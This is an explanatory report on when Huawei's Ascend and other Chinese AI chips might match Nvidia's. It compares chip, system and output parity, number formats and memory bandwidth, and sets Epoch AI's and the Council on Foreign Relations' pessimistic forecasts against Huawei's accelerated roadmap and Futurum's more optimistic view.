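# When Chinese AI chips could match the leading edge, and whether they need to

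## What parity between AI chips means and how it is measured

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Chinese companies sell rival chips, most importantly Huawei's Ascend line, but these trail Nvidia's by several years. The United States restricts China's purchases of finished chips and of the tools and parts for making them. Forecasts of when Chinese chips will catch up range from the late 2020s to the late 2030s. Whether they need to catch up is also disputed, since bigger systems, better software and better algorithms might let weaker hardware do the same work.

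Much of the argument over parity depends on what is being compared. Chip parity means that the best Chinese chip performs as well as the best Nvidia chip of the day. System parity means that a connected group of Chinese chips performs as well as Nvidia's connected system, however many chips each contains. Output parity means that Chinese makers produce as much total computing power in a year as Nvidia does. A country can have one kind of parity without the others. Huawei, for example, already claims to lead on systems, although its chips' published specifications fall far short of Nvidia's.

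### Inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that compared Huawei and Nvidia in detail in 2026, divides the package into logic and memory.

The logic die does the calculating. In 2017 Nvidia began adding units that multiply whole small matrices at once. The first version multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). A chip's peak speed is roughly the number of these units, times the steps each performs per cycle, times the cycles per second. More transistors allow more units, so peak speed depends heavily on how many transistors fit on a square millimetre.

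That density depends on the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology. The industry names nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm), though the names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. TSMC's N3P node, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, fits about 113 million with its best mass-production node, by Epoch AI's figures.

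Most of that difference comes from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on a wafer with light. The densest chips need extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use immersion DUV, which shines deep-ultraviolet light, with a longer wavelength, through a layer of water. To make finer features, they print one layer in several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of misalignment, so chips cost more to make and fewer of them work.

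The share of dies that work is the yield, and it falls steeply with size. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the chance that a die escapes them all is about

$$Y = e^{-AD},$$

where A is the die's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² and assumes that 70% of the dies work. At the same defect density only about 12% of 800 mm² dies would. Put two other sizes into the formula and a 665 mm² die yields about 18%, a 400 mm² die about 35%. Those are roughly the sizes of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950 (each package holds two). The newer chip has much less silicon in it, and yield is the likely reason: many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends far more on SMIC.

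The formula underestimates how many dies can be sold, because makers can switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest. Yields still differ widely between manufacturers. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields at 7 nm of under 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC.

The logic die also needs data, which AI chips keep in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of very fine wires. Capacity is how much data the memory holds, and memory bandwidth is how much data can move to or from the processor each second. When bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. Memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while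 memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double.

Packaging joins dies and memory into one device. Lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side on an interposer, a base layer of dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two dies of nearly the maximum size with eight stacks of HBM. Chipmakers using an older process node can also combine dies this way, but a larger package has more joints that can fail, and each failure wastes good dies and expensive memory.

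### Why number formats have to match

A chip's peak speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand times that. A FLOPS figure means little unless the reader knows how many bits each number takes up. FP16 uses sixteen bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 140 GB in FP16 and 35 GB in FP4, according to Chinese press reports cited by the market research firm TrendForce.

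As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits used to store each value doubles a chip's peak speed. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote on Huawei's chip plans, lists the Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, reaches 1.98 PFLOPS in FP8. The Ascend is therefore about half as fast in the same format, but comparing its FP4 figure with the H100's FP8 figure makes the two chips look equal.

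This problem occurs in chip marketing. Huawei advertised the Atlas 350, an accelerator card built on the 950, as 2.87 times as fast as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. The figure was for FP4, but as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the H20's generation has no native FP4, so nobody can check the ratio. Similarly, Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of Nvidia's progress, for comparing older chips at FP16 with newer ones at FP4, which gives nearly double the rate of improvement that they find.

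Even when two chips are compared in the same number format, the gap between them depends on which format is used, because chips divide their silicon differently between formats. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, does 2.25 PFLOPS in FP16, about 4.5 in FP8 and 13.5 in FP4. It is about 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950 in FP8 and 6.75 times as fast in FP4. Both comparisons are fair, and which matters more to a buyer depends on whether the buyer's models tolerate four-bit numbers. Recent Nvidia chips can also skip zeros in suitably arranged matrices, and speeds quoted for that "sparse" case should not be compared with ordinary, "dense" speeds. All the speeds here are dense.

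### Prefill and decode

Serving a language model has two stages, and different parts of the chip limit the speed of each. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's prompt at once. The chip can therefore use each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the parameters again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

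A rough calculation shows that decode spends far more time reading memory than doing arithmetic. In FP8, the 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 GB. On a chip with 1 PFLOPS and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, reading the parameters once takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.14 milliseconds. A single user could get at most 57 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators therefore serve many users together and read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads at about 125 simultaneous requests, or at a higher number because each request also has its own KV cache to read.

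Huawei built its 2026 chips around the split between prefill and decode, putting the same logic dies into two products. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT, for decode and training, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Xu described the memory in both as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because the bandwidth is low and, in a purported photograph, the memory modules sit too far from the logic for HBM. The memory seems closer to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. If so, the 950PR is partly a way to keep shipping chips while HBM is scarce.

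### One comparison with several answers

The 950DT is the Ascend chip to compare with Nvidia's best. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the first cluster built on it began operating only in November 2026. The table's specifications come from Xu, Epoch AI, and Blablová and Rahman. Both prices are Epoch AI's working assumptions.

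| | Nvidia H100 (2022) | Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | Nvidia B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP8 | 1.98 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | about 4.5 PFLOPS |
| Peak speed, FP4 | no native support | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 80 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.3 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Assumed price | – | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| FP4 speed per dollar | – | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS |
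| Bandwidth per dollar | – | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |

Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026 has half the arithmetic speed of a Nvidia chip from 2022 and slightly more memory bandwidth. It is 6.75 times slower than Nvidia's B300 in FP4 and has half the bandwidth. Per dollar, it gives less than a third of the B300's FP4 speed and the same bandwidth. The gap is large for someone who trains models or processes long prompts, because that work depends on arithmetic speed, but someone who mostly generates text for a few users at a time depends more on bandwidth and might find the Ascend a reasonable purchase.

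The tie in bandwidth per dollar is the least certain result here because the 950DT has no authoritative price. If the B300 cost $30,000, it would lead by half on that measure as well. A good price may also reflect subsidy more than engineering. Low yields make Chinese chips expensive to produce, and Blablová and Rahman note that state support has to cover some of the cost. All of these comparisons use peak specifications, and Nvidia's more mature software probably lets its chips reach a larger share of their peak in real use.

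### Lags, systems and output

Forecasters usually express chip parity as a lag in years, measured from when the leader first sold a chip as good as the follower's best. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 four years behind, based on a comparison with the H100. The Slovak research institute CEIAS, in *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), says that the best Chinese chips are closer to what Nvidia released about five years ago than to its current products. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the 950 has half the H100's arithmetic performance, which places it between the H100 of 2022 and its predecessor, the A100 of 2020, which had about a third. Applied strictly, the method gives a lag of four to six years on arithmetic and under four on memory bandwidth, where the 950DT beats the H100.

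A lag in years and a gap in performance are different quantities, and headlines often mix them up. If the leader's performance doubles every T years, a follower L years behind faces a gap of

$$\text{gap} = 2^{L/T}.$$

At the doubling times Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a four-year lag gives a gap of about 7 times in arithmetic and about 2.3 times in memory bandwidth. The actual gaps between the 950DT and the B300 are 6.75 times and 2 times. The close match in arithmetic is partly luck, since the doubling time is for FP16 and the gap is for FP4. The formula also implies that if the leader speeds up, the gap can grow even when the follower's lag stays constant.

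The trend also depends on the starting point and the format. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman compared the best Chinese and Western chips in FP16 and found a threefold gap, down from about tenfold in 2018. They concluded that Chinese hardware was catching up. A year later, the FP4 comparison showed a nearly sevenfold gap. By then, Nvidia had tuned its newer chip for FP4, and Huawei had moved to smaller dies.

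System parity is harder to define because the maker decides where a system ends. The usual unit is the scale-up domain, a group of chips joined by the fastest network so that they can work almost as one. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips. Xu compared it with Nvidia's NVL144 and claimed 6.7 times the computing power and 15 times the memory. The 144 counts dies, but the system has 72 packages, and Nvidia now calls it NVL72. By Xu's figures, Huawei therefore uses about 114 times as many packages to get 6.7 times the computing power, which implies that one Nvidia package has about as much computing power as 17 Ascend chips. The SuperPoD also fills 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres of floor, while Nvidia's system is a single rack.

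A vendor can always win a comparison like this by counting more chips as one system. Comparing systems that use the same amount of electricity or cost the same would be more informative, and so would examining their networks. Inside Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. At 8,192 chips, Huawei has to use a hierarchy in which distant chips communicate through shared and possibly congested links, and Epoch AI notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works. Huawei has also changed the size of its systems. In 2025 Xu planned a successor with 15,488 chips. According to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 财经网, the Ascend 960 SuperPoD had 4,096 chips by September 2026, with about the same total FP8 performance as the 8,192-chip Atlas 950.

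Measuring output parity requires adding up different chips, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated peak computing power of one H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, or uses FP16 for both if the chip lacks FP8, then multiplies by the number of chips made. The Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The older 910C, which has larger dies, counts as about 0.76 in FP16, so Huawei's newer chip counts for less than the one it replaces. This comparison is fair for raw arithmetic speed, but it omits the 950DT's gains in memory and shorter number formats. On the same measure, Huawei's total output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

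### The Chinese makers and the controls on them

Huawei designs its chips but relies on other companies to make most of the components. SMIC makes the logic dies. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and the smaller XMC is further behind. Firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian package the chips, a field in which China has decades of experience. CEIAS places SMIC's logic process three to five years behind TSMC's and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies.

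CEIAS ranks Cambricon next after Huawei among designers, followed by Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Tom's Hardware reports that Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also made sizeable deliveries. Biren is another contender. Together these companies have most of their home market. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip sales in 2026. That share is poor evidence of any kind of parity, because Nvidia could hardly ship to China that year.

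Four government decisions account for much of the present position:

- 2019: the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship EUV machines to China.
- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips, the A100 and H100 among them, and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- December 2024: the United States extended the controls to HBM. Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, by Epoch AI's count, and Huawei's production has drawn on them since.
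- January 2026: the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, with case-by-case licensing, though Geopolitical Monitor described sales as effectively stalled afterwards.

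## The case that Chinese chips stay years behind past 2030

Somala and Bye (2026) predict that Huawei will still be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, their answer to whether Huawei can close the gap is "almost certainly not". McGuire thinks Huawei is falling further behind, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He takes this as evidence that American export controls work and should stay.

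Both make the same basic argument. The computing power a company produces in a year is the number of chips it makes times the performance of each. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia and each one is weaker, so the two shortfalls multiply. Nvidia also increases both its chip output and the performance of each chip every year, so Huawei has to grow quickly just to keep its present share.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

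Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It worked out how many chips of each model the available memory could support. Multiplying each count by that model's rating in H100-equivalents gives close to Epoch's total of 880,000.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
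| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 328,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.58 on average | 869,000 |

The figure for the 950PR is the number Huawei reportedly planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's own plan, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

For Nvidia, the estimate is 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. Nvidia therefore makes about four times as many chips, each about 6.6 times as powerful on average, and its output is 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's share comes to just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at the extremes of the confidence intervals it reaches only 6%. (The 6.6 is close to the B300's 6.75-fold lead over the 950 in FP4, but that is a coincidence. H100-equivalents use FP8, where the B300 leads by only 4.5 times,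 and Nvidia's average is higher because its 2026 sales include the newer Rubin.)

McGuire had made a similar calculation nine months earlier with simpler assumptions. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. His high case doubles all three. Nvidia makes 4.5 million, 6.75 million and about 10.1 million in the same years. In the high case, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. In the median case, it falls from below 3% to 1%.

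The first of those years, 2025, is over, and the high case was more accurate. McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000, though much of that production used foreign parts. The median case was therefore off by a factor of two within a year, and skeptics of the whole position could fairly cite that error. But it hardly affects the conclusion, because doubling a 2.5% share gives only 5%.

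McGuire also claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output. His own numbers support this. If four million chips are equivalent to 2% of Nvidia's output, then 80 million, a hundred times the high figure for 2025, are equivalent to 40%.

He applies the same reasoning to systems. Huawei can claim that one SuperPoD outperforms one Nvidia rack, but each SuperPoD takes 8,192 chips. In the high case, Huawei could build about 600 of them by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks. Larger systems may help a customer with a very large job, but they do not add to the supply of chips.

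### Why the lag persists

To close a 26-fold gap with Nvidia in four years, Huawei would need to increase its output by an annual factor 2.3 times Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to go from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. If Nvidia kept up that pace until 2030, Huawei would need almost fivefold growth every year to catch up. Nvidia's projected growth is slower than the industry's recent trend. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

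Nvidia's individual chips also keep improving. Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, does 35 PFLOPS in FP4, while Huawei's Ascend 950 does 2. Epoch AI therefore expected the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire had forecast a gap of 17 times by the second half of that year, using the performance measure in the American export rules. Both forecasts relied on the companies' published roadmaps, so their near agreement is less impressive than it looks.

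The gap stays roughly constant when measured in years. Epoch AI identifies the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, as the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That is a lag of about four years. Huawei originally targeted 8 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 970, close to the roughly 9 implied by the B200's 2.25 PFLOPS in FP16. The report estimates a lag of three to four years for the whole period to 2030.

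A competent follower can usually gain on the leader because copying is easier than inventing and it can buy the same machines, but Huawei cannot buy those machines. Nvidia gains from both denser transistors and larger packages, and the two gains multiply. Huawei's manufacturer is stuck at roughly half the density, so Huawei depends mostly on using more silicon per package. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, so Huawei may not catch up even if it carries out its plans perfectly.

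### Why Epoch AI found a threefold gap in 2025

Epoch AI's July 2025 study, by Blablová and Rahman, estimated that the gap was three times and narrowing. Fourteen months later, the institute reported that it was nearly seven times and would soon be 17.5 times. Some of the difference between the two estimates reflects a real change in the gap, and some comes from the choice of chips and number formats.

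| Chips compared | Format | Nvidia, PFLOPS | Huawei, PFLOPS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 and 910C | FP16 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| B300 and 950 | FP16 | 2.25 | about 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B300 and 950 | FP4 | 13.5 | 2 | 6.75 |
| Rubin and 950 | FP4 | 35 | 2 | 17.5 |

The 950's FP16 speed in the second row is an estimate that assumes speed halves when the number of bits doubles. If that is right, the rise from 3 to 6.75 consists of two steps of about 1.5 times each. The first step reflects a real drop in the speed of Huawei's chip in the same format, because the 950 has much smaller dies than the 910C. The second step comes from switching the same chips from FP16 to FP4. Nvidia gave the B300 extra FP4 circuits, so the switch makes it six times as fast, compared with four times for the 950.

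The change in the last row is also real. The format and the Huawei chip are the same as in the row above, but Nvidia's chip is 2.6 times faster.

Comparing the 2025 chips in a different number format would have reversed part of the trend. The 910C has no native FP8 or FP4, so a user whose models worked well in FP4 would have compared about 9 PFLOPS on the B200 with 0.75 on the 910C, a twelvefold gap. Huawei gained ground for that user in 2026, when the 950 added FP4 and the gap fell to 6.75 times, but it lost ground for users who needed FP16. The optimistic reading of the 2025 study and the pessimistic reading of the 2026 report both depend partly on which user the reader has in mind.

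Memory bandwidth is a cleaner test because it does not depend on number formats. Blablová and Rahman found that it had improved by about 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% in others. They thought Chinese chips could reach parity as soon as the next generation if the improvement continued. This was too optimistic even on their own numbers, because the B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C, and a gap of that size takes about ten years to close at those growth rates. The 950DT later narrowed the gap to 2 times, with 4 TB/s against the B300's 8 TB/s. Nvidia then planned 22 TB/s for Rubin, which would widen the gap to 5.5 times, a jump that a steady trend fitted to several years of chips did not predict.

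Blablová and Rahman were less optimistic about Chinese chips in their 2025 study than its trend lines suggest. They expected China to remain at least one generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage, for the rest of the decade because of manufacturing and software. The two Epoch AI publications differ much more on the direction of the trend than on where China will be in 2030.

### Huawei's new schedule

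The projection of a 17.5-fold gap is already out of date. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, arrives in late 2027 with 4 PFLOPS in FP4. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved both to earlier dates. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reported that the next chip would come nine months early. The reference page *ascend 910* lists this chip, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the 960PR also has twice the expected FP4 performance. That would be about 8 PFLOPS.

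The 950 would have competed with Rubin for most of 2027 under the old schedule. The new schedule narrows the gap to about 9 times in the first quarter, if the 960DT has the 4 PFLOPS first planned, and to about 4.4 times when the 960PR arrives. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly slipped to 2028, so Rubin would probably remain the leader all year. The 17.5-times gap would then last only a few months around the end of 2026. The new schedule would also mean that McGuire was too pessimistic in saying Huawei would need two years to beat the H200.

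Somala and Bye, writing a week after the announcement, kept the estimate of a four-year lag. They noted that Huawei was now aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, rather than the fourfold improvement assumed in the full report. Seven times the 950's FP4 speed is 14 PFLOPS, slightly more than the B300 offered in 2025. If the 970 reaches that speed in 2028, Huawei's lag in FP4 will be three years.

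But Somala and Bye attribute much of the gain to a redesign for low-precision formats. If FP8 speeds stay as first planned, the 970 will do 4 PFLOPS in FP8, slightly less than the B200, and the lag in that format would remain about four years. Nvidia made the same kind of change with the B300, and an FP4 comparison will overstate Huawei's progress in the same way.

Total output should change less than either measure of chip performance. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Releasing a design earlier does not produce more memory or more working dies, and H100-equivalents do not count improvements that apply only to FP4. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made HBM once its foreign stockpile runs out. The new schedule does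 little to change that forecast, which depends heavily on how fast Chinese memory makers expand.

All of these dates and speeds are still promises, and they could be wrong in either direction. Huawei may miss its new targets, and Epoch AI thinks Rubin Ultra could be anywhere from no faster than Rubin to twice as fast.

### Huawei is not all of China

Using Huawei to represent China probably understates the manufacturing gap. McGuire estimates that 300,000 Cambricon chips would add 12% to Huawei's computing power in his high case for 2025. Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's. Including Cambricon's and Google's chips makes the gap about a fifth wider.

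Chinese companies also have more computing power than China's chip production alone would suggest, because they use foreign chips too. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks shipments through the supply chain, and its analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) conclude in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If half of that power went to cooling and the rest of the servers, the other half could run about a million H100s, which draw 700 watts each. That is slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, although the Nvidia chips probably accumulated over several years.

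*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report from the consultancy Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for the H200, the report projects a 12-fold American lead in 2027. By 2030 the lead is 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly. If Washington instead bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, the lead peaks at 7-fold and then falls to between 3-fold and 5-fold.

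The United States stays ahead in all four scenarios, which supports the general position. But in three of them its lead is only three to five times, far less than 26 times. Although these figures span a wide range, they are a better guide to what Chinese AI developers can do than Huawei's share of Nvidia's sales.

Satellite images provide some physical evidence too. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts the cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and works out how much computing equipment they could cool. It estimates that the site runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The images give an independent limit on the site's power use. However, the paper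 relies on Epoch AI's sales estimates to decide which chips fill the buildings, so it is only a partial check on those estimates.

### What could prove it wrong

Epoch AI allows that Huawei may eventually catch up. Huawei could outdo Nvidia at stacking logic dies, or improve its software enough to get much more performance from each chip. It could also gain access to a leading process node and greatly increase production. Epoch AI considers all of these unlikely to be enough by 2030.

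The position also assumes that export controls hold, and at the end of 2026 they were getting tighter. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes a November rule that stops Chinese firms from renting large quantities of chips they are barred from buying. He also expects Congress to ban all sales of immersion DUV machines to China by the end of the year. A ban would make the forecast more likely to hold for as long as China cannot build such machines itself. Looser controls on finished chips would give Chinese firms more computing power without making Chinese chips any better.

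The projections are much less informative about the years after 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and models neither company's output beyond that year. With a four-year lag in 2030, the date of parity depends on how fast the lag shrinks. Huawei would catch up with Nvidia in 2038 if it gained half a year every year from 2030, or in 2034 if it gained a full year every year.

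## The case that China reaches the leading edge by the mid-2030s

Chinese chips can reach parity by the mid-2030s only if their lag behind Nvidia starts shrinking soon and then shrinks fast. Optimists expect this to begin around 2028. They rely mostly on Huawei's published roadmap and on a home market that will buy whatever Huawei can make. The years after 2030 matter most to their case, because Epoch AI's forecast of a persistent lag ends in 2030 and Huawei hopes by then to have found ways around SMIC's low transistor density.

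### Huawei's roadmap

In September 2025 Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced new chips for each of the next three years and said computing speed would double with each generation. His successor, David Wang, revised the plan a year later.

| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date as of late 2026 | FP4 speed, PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | in production | 2 | 1.6 |
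| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | first cluster in November 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | about 8 | – |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 8, later about 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 | twice the 970 | – |
| Ascend 990 | – | 2030 | – | – |

AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the new dates for the 960, and DoNews' *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (2026) gives those for the 970 and 980. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the bandwidths of the 960 and 970. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with stacked logic in 2030. That chip would be the 990 if Huawei keeps to its yearly numbering.

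Huawei has brought both versions of the 960 forward and doubled the 960PR's FP4 target. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) is consistent with the doubling. It describes a 15,488-chip system that reaches 120 exaFLOPS (120,000 PFLOPS), or about 7.7 PFLOPS per chip. In 2025, Xu had promised half that total from the same number of chips.

Huawei's FP8 target seems not to have changed. Its new 4,096-chip SuperPoD has about the same FP8 performance as 8,192 of the older 950s, which works out to 2 PFLOPS per new chip, as originally planned.

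The earlier dates also matter less to buyers than they might seem to, because customers who want the whole system get it at most one quarter sooner. Huawei said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reports that SuperPoDs built on the 960 go on sale in the third quarter with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling. Xu had always promised the 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter.

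Huawei has kept to its chip schedule so far. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, and the first 950DT cluster started up in the fourth. But doubling chip speed every year would be new for the company. In Blablová and Rahman's table of chips, Huawei's best FP16 speed rose from 0.256 PFLOPS in 2019 to 0.752 in 2024, a doubling every 3.2 years. The 950 is also slower at FP16 than the chip it replaced.

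If Huawei did double its chips' speed every year, parity with Nvidia in the mid-2030s would be a reasonable forecast. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's FP16 speed has doubled every 1.43 years. Starting from the 6.75-fold gap between the 950 and the B300 at the end of 2026, Huawei would catch up in about nine years, early in 2036. From the 17.5-fold gap with Rubin, it would take until 2040. Even the earlier date requires about nine doublings in a row, which would make a chip 512 times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only 20% to transistor density.

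Huawei hopes to escape that limit by stacking logic dies, and aims for a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.4 nm process by 2029, so Huawei would be two years behind on density if it succeeds. But TSMC's customers can stack dies too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chip to stack two layers of 1.6 nm logic in 2028, for more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre. If Huawei's target refers to a single layer of 1.4 nm logic, that layer would have to be about twice as dense as a 1.6 nm layer to match Feynman three years later.

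In the same speech, Xu repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would trail in process nodes "for a relatively long time", and he did not predict that Chinese manufacturing would catch up. He planned to compete by building larger systems.

### What each forecast predicts

Forecasts of China "catching up" differ in date, but they differ more in the event they predict.

| Source | Event | Date |
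|---|---|---|
| Futurum | SMIC makes 5 nm chips at production yields | end of 2027 |
| Futurum | Huawei's chips are within one generation of Nvidia's installed base | 2028 |
| Convequity | Huawei's new chip equals Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 design | 2028 |
| Futurum | Chinese software matches CUDA for training and inference | 2030 |
| Huawei | Stacked logic reaches a density equivalent to 1.4 nm | 2031 |

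Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known person to say that China is close, though he has not given a date. Blablová and Rahman quote him in 2025: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." He knows the competition well, but he also wants permission to sell to China. He had personally lobbied President Trump over the H20, warning that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion. The claim that China will soon manage without Nvidia supports his argument that export controls give up a market without any benefit.

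Huang was more specific in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that Nvidia's chips were better but that Chinese manufacturers were not stuck at 7 nm and would keep advancing. Many people who expect Chinese chips to stay behind would agree with both statements.

The interview is a main source for *Escape Velocity* (2026), an essay by the technology research firm Futurum. The essay gives the clearest dated forecast on the optimistic side. "Escape velocity" is the point at which further American controls no longer limit what Chinese AI developers can do, and Futurum sets five conditions for reaching it. Futurum considers the conditions for energy and research talent already met, and expects China to meet those for memory and chips by 2028 and software by 2030.

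Futurum's condition for chips is much weaker than parity, since Huawei only has to come within one generation of the Nvidia chips already installed around the world. Futurum says outright that China will not match Blackwell. If most installed Nvidia chips in 2028 are Blackwells, one generation behind means the H100. Huawei's 960DT should match the H100 in FP8 in early 2027, with 2 PFLOPS to the H100's 1.98. Huawei could therefore reach Futurum's milestone a year early and still be more than four years behind Nvidia's newest chip, as Epoch AI expects.

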